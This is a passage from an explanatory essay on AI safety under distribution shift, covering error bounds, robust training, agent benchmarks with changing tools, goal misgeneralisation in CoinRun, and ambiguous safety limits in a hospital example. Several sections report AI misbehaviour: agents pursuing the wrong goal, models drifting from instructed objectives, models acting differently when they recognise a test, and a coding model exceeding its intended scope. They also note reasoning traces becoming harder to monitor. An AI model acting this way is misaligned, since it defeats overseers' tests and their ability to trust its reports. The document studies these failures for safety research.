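Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution will do well on another. They proved an upper bound on its error. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows, the bound is:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ d + λ

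Here d measures the distance between the old and new data. For each pair of classifiers in the family the developer is choosing from, the rate at which the two disagree about old patients can differ from the rate for new patients. The distance is twice the largest such difference. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new errors that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

The proof compares the hospital's model with h\*, the classifier with the lowest combined error. On new patients, the hospital's model can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new patients is at most their rate on old patients plus ½ d. On old patients, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of the hospital's model on new patients is therefore at most its error on old patients plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h\*'s errors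 on old and new patients.

If the model errs on 11% of old patients, ½ d is 3% and λ is 8%, then the model will err on at most 22% of new patients. The hospital can estimate d without knowing who is infected. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can compute a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The harder the records are to tell apart, the closer the two distributions are, at least as far as that family of classifiers can detect.

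But the hospital can't estimate λ without diagnoses for the new patients, and concept shift can make λ large while d stays at zero. If the readings look exactly as before but one patient in twenty has a different true status, no single classifier can have a combined error below 5%. Ben-David and colleagues expected such differences in labelling to be small in practice. That is reasonable for two of their examples, spam filters and grammar, but a hospital can't assume it for an infection that mutates.

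Later researchers tried to shrink d by training models to represent old and new data alike. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case in which a representation learned this way had a smaller d but a much higher best joint error, λ, than an ordinary pre-trained one. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), there is no guarantee for the new data if λ is too large. The review also describes a different bound that holds under the covariate shift assumption that p(y | x) is the same in both domains.

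Even a tight bound would be of little use to the hospital, because it gives missed infections and false alarms equal weight. To guarantee at most 25 misses per 1,000 this way, the hospital would need a bound of 2.5% on all errors, but the model already gets 11% of familiar patients wrong. The bound has other versions for other ways of scoring errors, and the hospital would need one that counts only misses.

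### Minimising the worst loss

Developers can also prepare for shift during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data at hand. Distributionally robust optimisation, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe along with many related methods, minimises the worst average loss over a chosen set of distributions Q:

choose the model f that minimises the largest value of R(f, q) for any q in Q

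R(f, q) is the average loss of model f on distribution q. For the hospital, let the loss be the number of misses per 1,000 patients, and let Q contain every ward in which between 40% and 80% of patients are elderly, with one patient in ten infected as before. The present model misses 20 when 40% of patients are elderly and 32 when 80% are. The supplier has another version that misses 25% of infected elderly patients and 20% of infected younger ones, so it misses 22 and 24 respectively. Worst-case optimisation selects the second version because its largest loss is 24 instead of 32, although it misses two more per 1,000 than the present model in an ordinary month.

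The result depends on Q, so the calculation doesn't protect against the new strain, which lies outside Q. If the supplier adds every conceivable strain, including ones that look like perfect health, the only model with an acceptable worst case is one that flags everybody, which gives the doctors no information. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the technique as making systems more robust to predefined changes.

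### From cleaning robots to software agents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a cleaning robot as its running example. Harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well when the data distribution changes and can detect when it is performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

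In 2016, researchers could usually compare new data with a known training set. That is much harder with a large language model, whose training data covers much of what people have written. Recent benchmarks therefore tend to alter a task in a controlled way and measure how far performance falls. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) applied this approach to language models that play characters. Its 17,000 samples included changes to the user, the character and the composition of the dialogue, and performance fell further as the shifts became more severe.

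In 2026 much of this work concerned agents. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents repair the same bug in original software and in rewritten versions that behave the same way. The rewrites swapped the branches of conditions, renamed variables and inserted code that never runs, including decoys containing words from the bug report. This is close to pure covariate shift, because the code looks different but has to pass the same tests.

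The experiment used 54 bugs from two benchmarks and 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. For each bug, an agent made 20 attempts on the original code and one on each of 20 randomly rewritten variants. The average success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points on the variants, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations. That is a fairly good result for the agents, although an attacker who searched for damaging variants instead of generating them at random could lower success rates further. The agents' spending on tokens (the units of text that models process) also rose by up to 22.9%, which success rates don't measure.

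No model was the most robust in every setting. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust on one benchmark with a simple agent program and the most brittle with a more elaborate one. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends jointly on the model, the software around it and the task. A supplier that changes only the agent software therefore can't assume that its old robustness results still hold.

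Agents also depend on tools that other people maintain. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the published histories of 515 servers that give language models access to outside tools. By the latest version, developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools. To measure the effect, the researchers had a language model revise 123 servers over five rounds. They tested 12 models on 201 tasks with the original servers, then with the versions from rounds three and five. Another language model scored how well each agent fulfilled its task, from 1 to 10.

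| Model | Original tools | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 |

The three strongest models started with almost the same score, but only Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near its original score. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the 12, had the steadiest score of these four, but Liu, Hu and colleagues regard a score that low as failure. They subtract the variation between versions from a model's average score, so a model has to be both good and steady to rank high.

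In one case, an agent handled a request for train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city and found all the trains. After an update, the tool's description mentioned looking up station codes, and the agent searched only one station in each city. The tool still worked, but the score fell from a perfect 10 to 5. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35% among the three strongest models, while violations of the tools' syntax did not rise significantly.

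It is less clear that the benchmark measures adaptation. In the main test the agents had no memory of the earlier tools, so they could not have been relying on old habits. The drop seems to show that the changed tools were harder to use. Liu, Hu and colleagues found smaller but similar drops, from 4.1% to 12.3%, on real past versions of some servers. Those drops, too, may have occurred only because the older tools were less capable.

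*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a system over time. Its terminal benchmark turns each of 89 command-line tasks into a chain of four or five versions. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page, but the publishing method, folder, permissions and rules for code branches change between versions. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the individual versions but solved every version in only 31.8% of the chains.

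The lower figure does not mean that GPT-5.5 got worse as the tasks changed. Its failures must have been concentrated in certain chains, because if they had been spread at random, it would have completed only about 10% of the chains (0.628 to the fifth power). The two measures can rank models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 53.8% of the versions, fewer than GPT-5.5, but completed more chains, 39.3%. For a safety claim that covers every month of a year, chain completion is the better measure, because one bad month makes the claim false. When Xu and colleagues added a record of how the agent's memory had changed and why, GPT-5.5 completed 45.5% of the chains.

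In all of these agent tests, the change is complete before the agent starts work. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, distinguishes such static shifts from changes that arise during a run. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) tested changes during a run by having simulated customers switch goals mid-conversation. In airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered in 92.2% of cases and a Gemini model in 48.6%. Both models are now old, but the measure is still useful. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of models that adapt by reading a record of their past interactions, argues that good results on unfamiliar tasks do not show that a model can recover from a change. Such a model can keep relying on outdated evidence even though its weights never change. The survey recommends measuring how quickly performance returns after a shift and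 testing models with deliberately stale records.

### Which shifts can occur

A benchmark result covers the shifts that its designers included, and a mathematical guarantee covers the shifts that its assumptions allow. Nobody can guarantee robustness without such assumptions, because old data alone can't rule out a shift that makes the model fail. For any frozen model that leaves some patients unflagged, one can describe a ward in which exactly those patients are infected, and the model would miss all of them, however well it did before.

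A wrong assumption can even make a dangerous month look like a good one. Suppose that the hospital assumes that only label shift occurs, so sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%. It can then estimate the infected share (p) from the number of flags, without waiting for diagnoses:

flags per 1,000 patients = 800p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 700p

The hospital correctly estimates that 10% of patients are infected in a normal month, when there are 170 flags, and 2% in the quiet month, when there are 114. When the disease changes and sensitivity falls to 60%, there are 150 flags. The hospital then calculates that about 7.1% of patients are infected and that the model is missing about 14 per 1,000, fewer than in a normal month. In fact, 10% are infected and the model is missing 40 per 1,000.

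Even when the assumption is correct, the guarantee covers only the performance that the developer chose to measure. Suppose that the supplier trained the model on past infection tests and counted untested patients as uninfected. If doctors everywhere tend to test the same kinds of patient, the model could match the records in every hospital, and so count as robust, while harming the same neglected patients in each by overlooking their infections. A capable agent may also keep its skills in new conditions but use them to pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.

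### Detecting a shift, abstaining and falling back

A defender of robustness can argue that a system does not have to perform well under every shift if it detects when it is likely to perform badly. Amodei and colleagues suggested that such a system could ask people for information or switch to a conservative policy. The safety claim would then cover both the model and this fallback.

The hospital could look for a shift by training a second classifier to tell this month's records from last year's. This would detect the increase in elderly patients, but would miss a disease that changes which patients are infected without changing the overall pattern of readings. To detect that, the hospital needs diagnoses, such as those from random tests of unflagged patients. The second classifier would also raise false alarms about harmless changes, such as a new format for doctors' notes.

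The model could also abstain on individual patients. Suppose that in the month when it misses 40 infected patients per 1,000, it refers the 100 patients it is least sure about to a nurse, who reliably recognises the infection. If those 100 include 20 of the 40, misses fall to 20 and the hospital stays within its limit. If they include only 4, because the model is confidently wrong about the rest, it still misses 36. Abstaining therefore works only if the model is still less sure about the cases it gets wrong after the shift, and Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognisers that were confident when wrong.

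Falling back requires less of the model. Ullrich and colleagues note that an AI system can be limited or replaced with a traditional one when it crosses a safety threshold. This approach can be used with many kinds of system, but it limits what the AI can do. The hospital has a good fallback in nurses who check every patient, if it keeps enough of them. An agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may not have one, because stopping could leave some records in the old database and some in the new. Its developer has to design the task so that the agent can always reach a safe stopping point.

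### The antifragile argument against fixed certificates

While these replies aim for systems that survive a shift, Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, want systems that improve because of it. They borrow the word "antifragile" from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for things that benefit from shocks. They object to treating robustness as something a developer establishes once, with a benchmark or a certificate, before release. They argue that environments keep changing after that test, that nobody's picture of the world is complete, and that a system that never meets new challenges may lose its ability to handle them. They also argue that a certificate can add to the danger by making developers overconfident.

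Jin and Lee define a robustness gap at time t:

gap(t) = V(π\*) − V(π(t))

V is the value that a policy achieves in the real world. π\* is the best possible policy, and π(t) is the policy that looks best given what the developers currently believe about the world. If they believe a disaster is impossible, π(t) may lead to it. Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if the average gap in V between π\* and π(t) falls over time, and fragile if it rises. They doubt that the gap stays constant for many systems, because threats accumulate against a system that doesn't change.

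They support this with a theorem. In any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture of the world that makes a catastrophically bad policy look best. They conclude that such failures are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem shows only that a disastrous mistake is possible, not that every developer makes one. It does support the weaker conclusion that a developer who tests only within its own picture of the world can't rule out that the picture is wrong, which is enough to count against one-off certificates.

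The definition of antifragility also has problems. Suppose that in the first month of a new strain the hospital misses 30 more patients per 1,000 than it would with the best possible policy. It retrains the model, and the gap falls to 18 in the second month and 12 in the third. The average gap falls from 30 to 24 to 20, so the system counts as antifragile. In the fourth month another strain arrives and the gap is 40. The average rises to 25, and whether the system counts as antifragile now depends on how many months are counted. A model that improved steadily through four months without any shock would also meet the definition, so a falling average does not show that a shock helped. To calculate the gap, the hospital has to know how well the best possible policy would have done, and Jin and Lee accept that in practice people may have to use the best policy they can construct.

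They also concede that no method can guarantee the gap will reach zero, and that shrinking it where disasters are rare and feedback is sparse remains an open problem. They present antifragility as an addition to robustness, which has to keep the system safe while it learns. They want most of the stress to come from simulations and small trials in which failures are recoverable. The hospital, for example, might test its model every month against invented strains and retrain it on those it misses. It would still have to repeat the sensitivity test on real patients after each retraining.

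## When skills carry over to new conditions and goals do not

A delivery robot that has only worked indoors may get stuck at the first kerb it meets because it lacks the skill to cross it. Another robot may cross the city without trouble but leave the parcel at the wrong house because the house has a blue door, as every correct address did in training. The second robot shows goal misgeneralisation, because it has kept its skills but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) argues that this failure may be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

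### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels it was at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

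Training could not have prevented this, because "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put this formally. Let R be the intended reward, R′ the reward for some other goal, π the agent's policy, and π(R) the policy that earns the most R. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if:

- in training, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
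- in the new conditions, π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) is not close to π(R)

Reinforcement learning changes an agent only through reward, so where R and R′ agree, the reward does not push the agent towards one over the other. The agent then tends to learn whichever goal is easier.

The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, from goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. Its example of misspecification is human feedback that made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were right without improving the answers. A better reward can remedy misspecification, but CoinRun needed different training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training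 levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere.

That remedy is easy to apply if the developer already suspects that the agent is heading for the wall. But the developer of a general-purpose agent has no list of everything that happened to coincide with success in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that, for agents in general, if the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other environments.

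Test scores can also hide the failure. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which looks like partial success. But a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two checks for telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill. One measures performance on levels where the intended and unintended goals coincide, and the other scores the agent by the unintended goal. An agent that does well on both checks but poorly when scored by the intended goal has kept its skills.

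### The same failure in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles CoinRun. The researchers trained language models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same training.

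Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the correct number and then chose the wrong option, usually A, so the models had not simply forgotten their maths. This happened on 66% of questions as judged by another language model, but on 19% according to a mechanical check of the last number in the reasoning. When the answers were shuffled during training, the two figures were 6% and zero.

Mishra and colleagues then continued training with shuffled options. This repaired some models, but in two of three training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. That test had only 50 questions, so the figure is rough. Still, the result suggests that a developer could correct a model, confirm the correction on the original task and release it with the fault.

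"Choose A" is barely a goal, and these models did not act in an environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is closer to the original problem. Its language-model agent moved around a grid towards a target. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the target every time. A key that had no use still influenced the agent's path, perhaps because keys in games usually mean progress. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

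Agents can also drift from a goal they are instructed to pursue. *Technical Report* (2025) tested agents in a simulated investment fund, where they had to pursue one objective, such as profit, under pressure to pursue another, such as lower emissions. All of them drifted from their instructions to some extent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and the older GPT-4o-mini. All except GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the fund experiments. Most of the models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler.

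This shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong goal from a mistake, although it is not strictly goal misgeneralisation, because the goal came from a prompt and not from training. Some models spent new money on profitable stocks, as instructed, but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the instructions required the agents to use the whole budget and the same models had done so in other settings. However, GPT-5-mini had trouble under a vaguer prompt but kept to the goal once the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget, so at least some of its apparent drift was a misunderstanding.

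### When "infection" stops meaning one thing

The designers of CoinRun knew they meant the coin, but people who set a goal or a safety limit in the real world may find that they had never decided what they meant. Stuart Armstrong, first author of the CoinRun paper above, calls this model splintering, which he and his colleagues describe as a change in conditions so great that once-valid definitions and concepts stop being valid. A concept splinters when it has several natural extensions that agree on the old cases and disagree on the new ones.

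The hospital's limit of 25 missed infections per 1,000 patients can become ambiguous without any change in its patients. Suppose the laboratory's old test could detect a microbe only in large amounts. Everyone who tested positive was ill, needed treatment and could infect others, so nobody had to say which of these made a patient "infected". The laboratory then buys a test that detects traces. In a normal month, the new test finds the same 100 ill patients per 1,000 and another 60 who carry the microbe but are well and need no treatment. Of those carriers, 20 can infect others. The model flags 80 of the ill patients and 10% of the carriers, the same rate as for anyone else who is not ill.

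| Meaning of "infected" | Infected per 1,000 | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and in need of treatment | 100 | 20 |
| Able to infect others | 120 | 38 |
| Positive on the new test | 160 | 74 |

The hospital is within its limit under one meaning and at nearly three times the limit under another. A monitor for distribution shift in the patients' readings would detect nothing if those readings don't include the new test result. The hospital can't use old records to choose between the three meanings, because every old case is classified the same way under all three. This goes beyond the concept shift discussed earlier, where a correct new answer exists and the model gets it wrong, because the hospital first has to decide what the correct answer is. It also differs from a change in people's goals, since the hospital may still want exactly what it wanted before.

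Armstrong and colleagues propose that an agent should notice such ambiguities and ask. In CoinRun, their agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then choose the intended one from a pair of images. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A cautious version that pursued the average of both goals without asking got it in 65.42%. The method is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

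Asking also works best when somebody knows the answer. A doctor choosing whom to treat would say "infected" means ill, while a nurse allocating isolation beds would say it means able to infect others, and each is right for their own decision. The hospital probably needs two limits instead of its previous one, and may need two models, because a model trained to flag every positive test would encourage doctors to treat people who are well.

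### What "tested safe" can mean

Whatever the limit, the hospital has to test the model against it, and the test conditions may differ from those on the ward. If the hospital tested its infection model on completed records, the model had every laboratory result. On the ward, some results arrive hours later, so the model's sensitivity may be lower in use. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Likewise, the CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests in which the coin was at the right end of the level.

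Capable language models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, as in the Anthropic experiments described earlier. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) write in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that extensive evidence of it already exists in frontier models and that it undermines the relevance of evaluations. To study such failures, they built small models whose behaviour depended on a label in front of each question. Training on questions with one label raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63%, but reduced accuracy on the same questions with the other label from 40% to zero. In another experiment, the labels were years, and a model trained on tasks marked 2025 performed poorly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027.

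Barzdukas and colleagues designed these models to fail, so the results don't show how often ordinary models do. But they rule out the common assumption that a model which can do a task in a test will also do it in use. They also matter for any safety claim that covers a period of time, because the date is a condition that a test can't hold fixed.

Evaluation awareness can make a test result much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful behaviour. If r is the true rate of harm per run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% for n = 1,000 gives an upper limit on r of about 0.3%. Now suppose the model classifies 950 of the runs as tests and 50 as real, and may behave differently in the two cases. Only the 50 are evidence about its behaviour in situations it classifies as real, and they give an upper limit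 of about 6%, roughly twenty times higher. If the model classifies every run as a test, the results set no upper limit on the rate of harm in situations it classifies as real.

OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in its own results. Its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company used the Hugging Face incident to build a new evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In the same safety documentation, OpenAI lists evaluation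 awareness among the limits on what its alignment evaluations reveal about generalisation.

The fall from 48% to zero is too large to dismiss. But the score alone can't show whether the model has become better at staying within its authority generally or mainly in situations resembling this evaluation. The simulation seems to be better evidence because its tasks came from real work, and there the improvement was a halving. The two tests measured different things, so the halving doesn't contradict the zero, but it is a reason not to expect zero across Astra's work in general.

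Developers can look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. If so, it will be harder to estimate how many of 1,000 test runs the model took to be real.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less reliable in a test than it would be in use. Menon and colleagues found signs of such awareness in some of their transcripts. They suggest that a model may have followed a user's latest message over its original instructions because it took the situation to be a test of flexibility.

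"Tested safe" is therefore a claim about the test conditions and any others where there is reason to expect the same behaviour. The hospital can get that reason fairly easily by running the model on live patients for a month without showing anyone the flags, while nurses check every patient as they would during an outbreak. The trial then differs from actual use mainly in that staff do not act on the flags. The developer of a powerful agent has a harder choice, because a realistic trial may give the agent access to real systems and people before anyone has established that this is safe.

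### Defining safety by goals

Some of these difficulties would disappear if safety depended on what a system is trying to achieve rather than on how it behaved in a list of situations. Knowing that the CoinRun agent was heading for the right-hand end would have let someone predict its failure on untried levels, whereas a record of successful levels, however long, would not.

There is some evidence that trained agents have goals in a sense that supports prediction. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then put the agents in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Nothing in training required the agents' choices among these pairs to be consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the choice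 between A and B as:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. So two agents that perform the final task equally well may have different goals because of their different training histories, and testing only that task would not reveal the difference.

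But Brown and Young obtained those scores by observing the agents' behaviour in a few hundred mazes, and the goals they inferred supported predictions about other mazes of the same kind. They could not have inferred the goals from the training task alone. In their mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

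A system may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had two trained parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the actor kept moving right through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. The agent's actions suggest that its goal was to move right, but the critic's estimates suggest that the goal was to reach the wall, and examining the critic did not show which was correct.

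Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether a system has a goal. It compares the probability of the system's path if the system were pursuing one of a set of possible rewards with the probability if it were following some fixed rule of behaviour. The test worked well in a small grid world, where it gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the target's old location and about 7% to one that got stuck. But someone must first choose the set of possible rewards and say how likely each one is. The researchers concede that this is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments.

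A system with the right goal could still be unsafe. A hospital model might have the sole goal of finding infected patients and still miss half of those with a new strain. Its goal would also be incomplete until someone decided whether carriers count. Safety claims must therefore remain about behaviour and its effects, and goals should be treated as hypotheses about how the system will behave in untested conditions.

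A developer can use such hypotheses to choose which tests to run. Suppose nearly every infected patient in the hospital's training records had a blood culture because a doctor already suspected an infection. The model may have learned to find either infections or patients whom doctors already suspect of having one. The hospital can repeat its test on the same 1,000 infected patients with the culture orders removed from their records. If the model now flags 450 of them, down from 820, it was relying heavily on the doctors' suspicions and is likely to miss the patients whom nobody suspects.

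## Whether intelligence is a fixed property or a process in time

All the definitions of safety so far involve testing a system at one time and making a claim about later times. Some researchers think intelligence makes this especially difficult, because they see it as a process rather than a fixed property. But "process" can mean several things, and they don't all have the same consequences for safety.

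### One score for each agent

The best-known mathematical definition treats intelligence as a property. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and took from them the idea that intelligence measures how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

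- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
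- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second scores about 0.106. An agent that earns 0.4 and 1 has a higher total reward but scores only about 0.081, because it does worse in the simpler environment, which has more weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess.

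Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this reason for the weights.

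An agent can learn without any change in its rule, π, because π takes the agent's whole history as input. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, one head is the best guess. A more complex agent can count the heads and change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. Its rule stays the same throughout, so one score covers both its early mistakes and its later successes.

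The score still depends on how much early success counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that averages 0.2 over 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Total reward in each environment is at most 1, so rewards must eventually shrink or stop, and the environment determines how much an early reward matters. The hospital makes a similar choice when it decides whether its limit of 25 missed cases per 1,000 patients applies to every month or to the year's average.

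### Definitions that require learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls skill "merely the crystallized output of the process of intelligence". A developer can give a system almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. Suppose two infection models start with the same knowledge and both learn to flag 80% of patients with a new strain, one from 50 confirmed cases and the other from 5,000. Testing them after training would give the same result, even though the first learned far more efficiently.

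Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet ties intelligence to a scope of tasks and rejects a universal scale. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but the human body is unsuited to most of the universe, including the surface of Venus. On this view, a claim about intelligence needs a stated scope, just as a safety claim needs stated operating conditions.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, makes learning even more central by defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Real systems work under this restriction because, as *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out, any actual machine has limited storage and processing speed. By Wang's definition, a model that doesn't adapt while in use isn't intelligent during that use, however well it performs. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang,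 suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people describe animals and human experts.

Intelligence can be a property even though learning takes time. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, one speaker has always thought of intelligence as a capacity and suggests that the process is skill acquisition. That seems right. A system's efficiency at learning can be a property of the system, just as fuel consumption is a property of a car even though it shows only when the car is driven.

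### Different meanings of "process"

Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, a short essay, argues that scientists should stop treating intelligence as a static property. It proposes that behaviour such as tool use and cooperation is a side effect of a physical process that tends to maximise future freedom of action. Such a process exists only over an extended period.

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the dynamical hypothesis, which says that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, meaning that their states change over time according to some law. He held that the mathematics of such change is the right way to understand them. One of his examples was the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning weights rises and closes the steam valve, which slows the engine and lowers the weights. The governor controls the speed without measuring it and then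 calculating a correction.

Enactive accounts of mind place more emphasis on the environment. They hold that thinking is the activity of a body dealing with its environment, and some connect it with viability, the ability to keep critical quantities within their limits. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) relates these accounts to the view that intelligent behaviour comes from particular pairings of agent and environment. It uses the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking distance and direction. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles.

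Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to examine an agent's place in the world. Alexei, who plays a video game, is like the agents that traditional theories describe. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. He never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she can't hold an accurate model of the world because she is smaller than it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. She can improve herself, but she may change her goals by mistake when she does.

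AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, resembles Alexei. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that its actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that the theory's usual guarantees don't apply if the environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments that meet a certain standard of computability, and an environment containing another AIXI doesn't.

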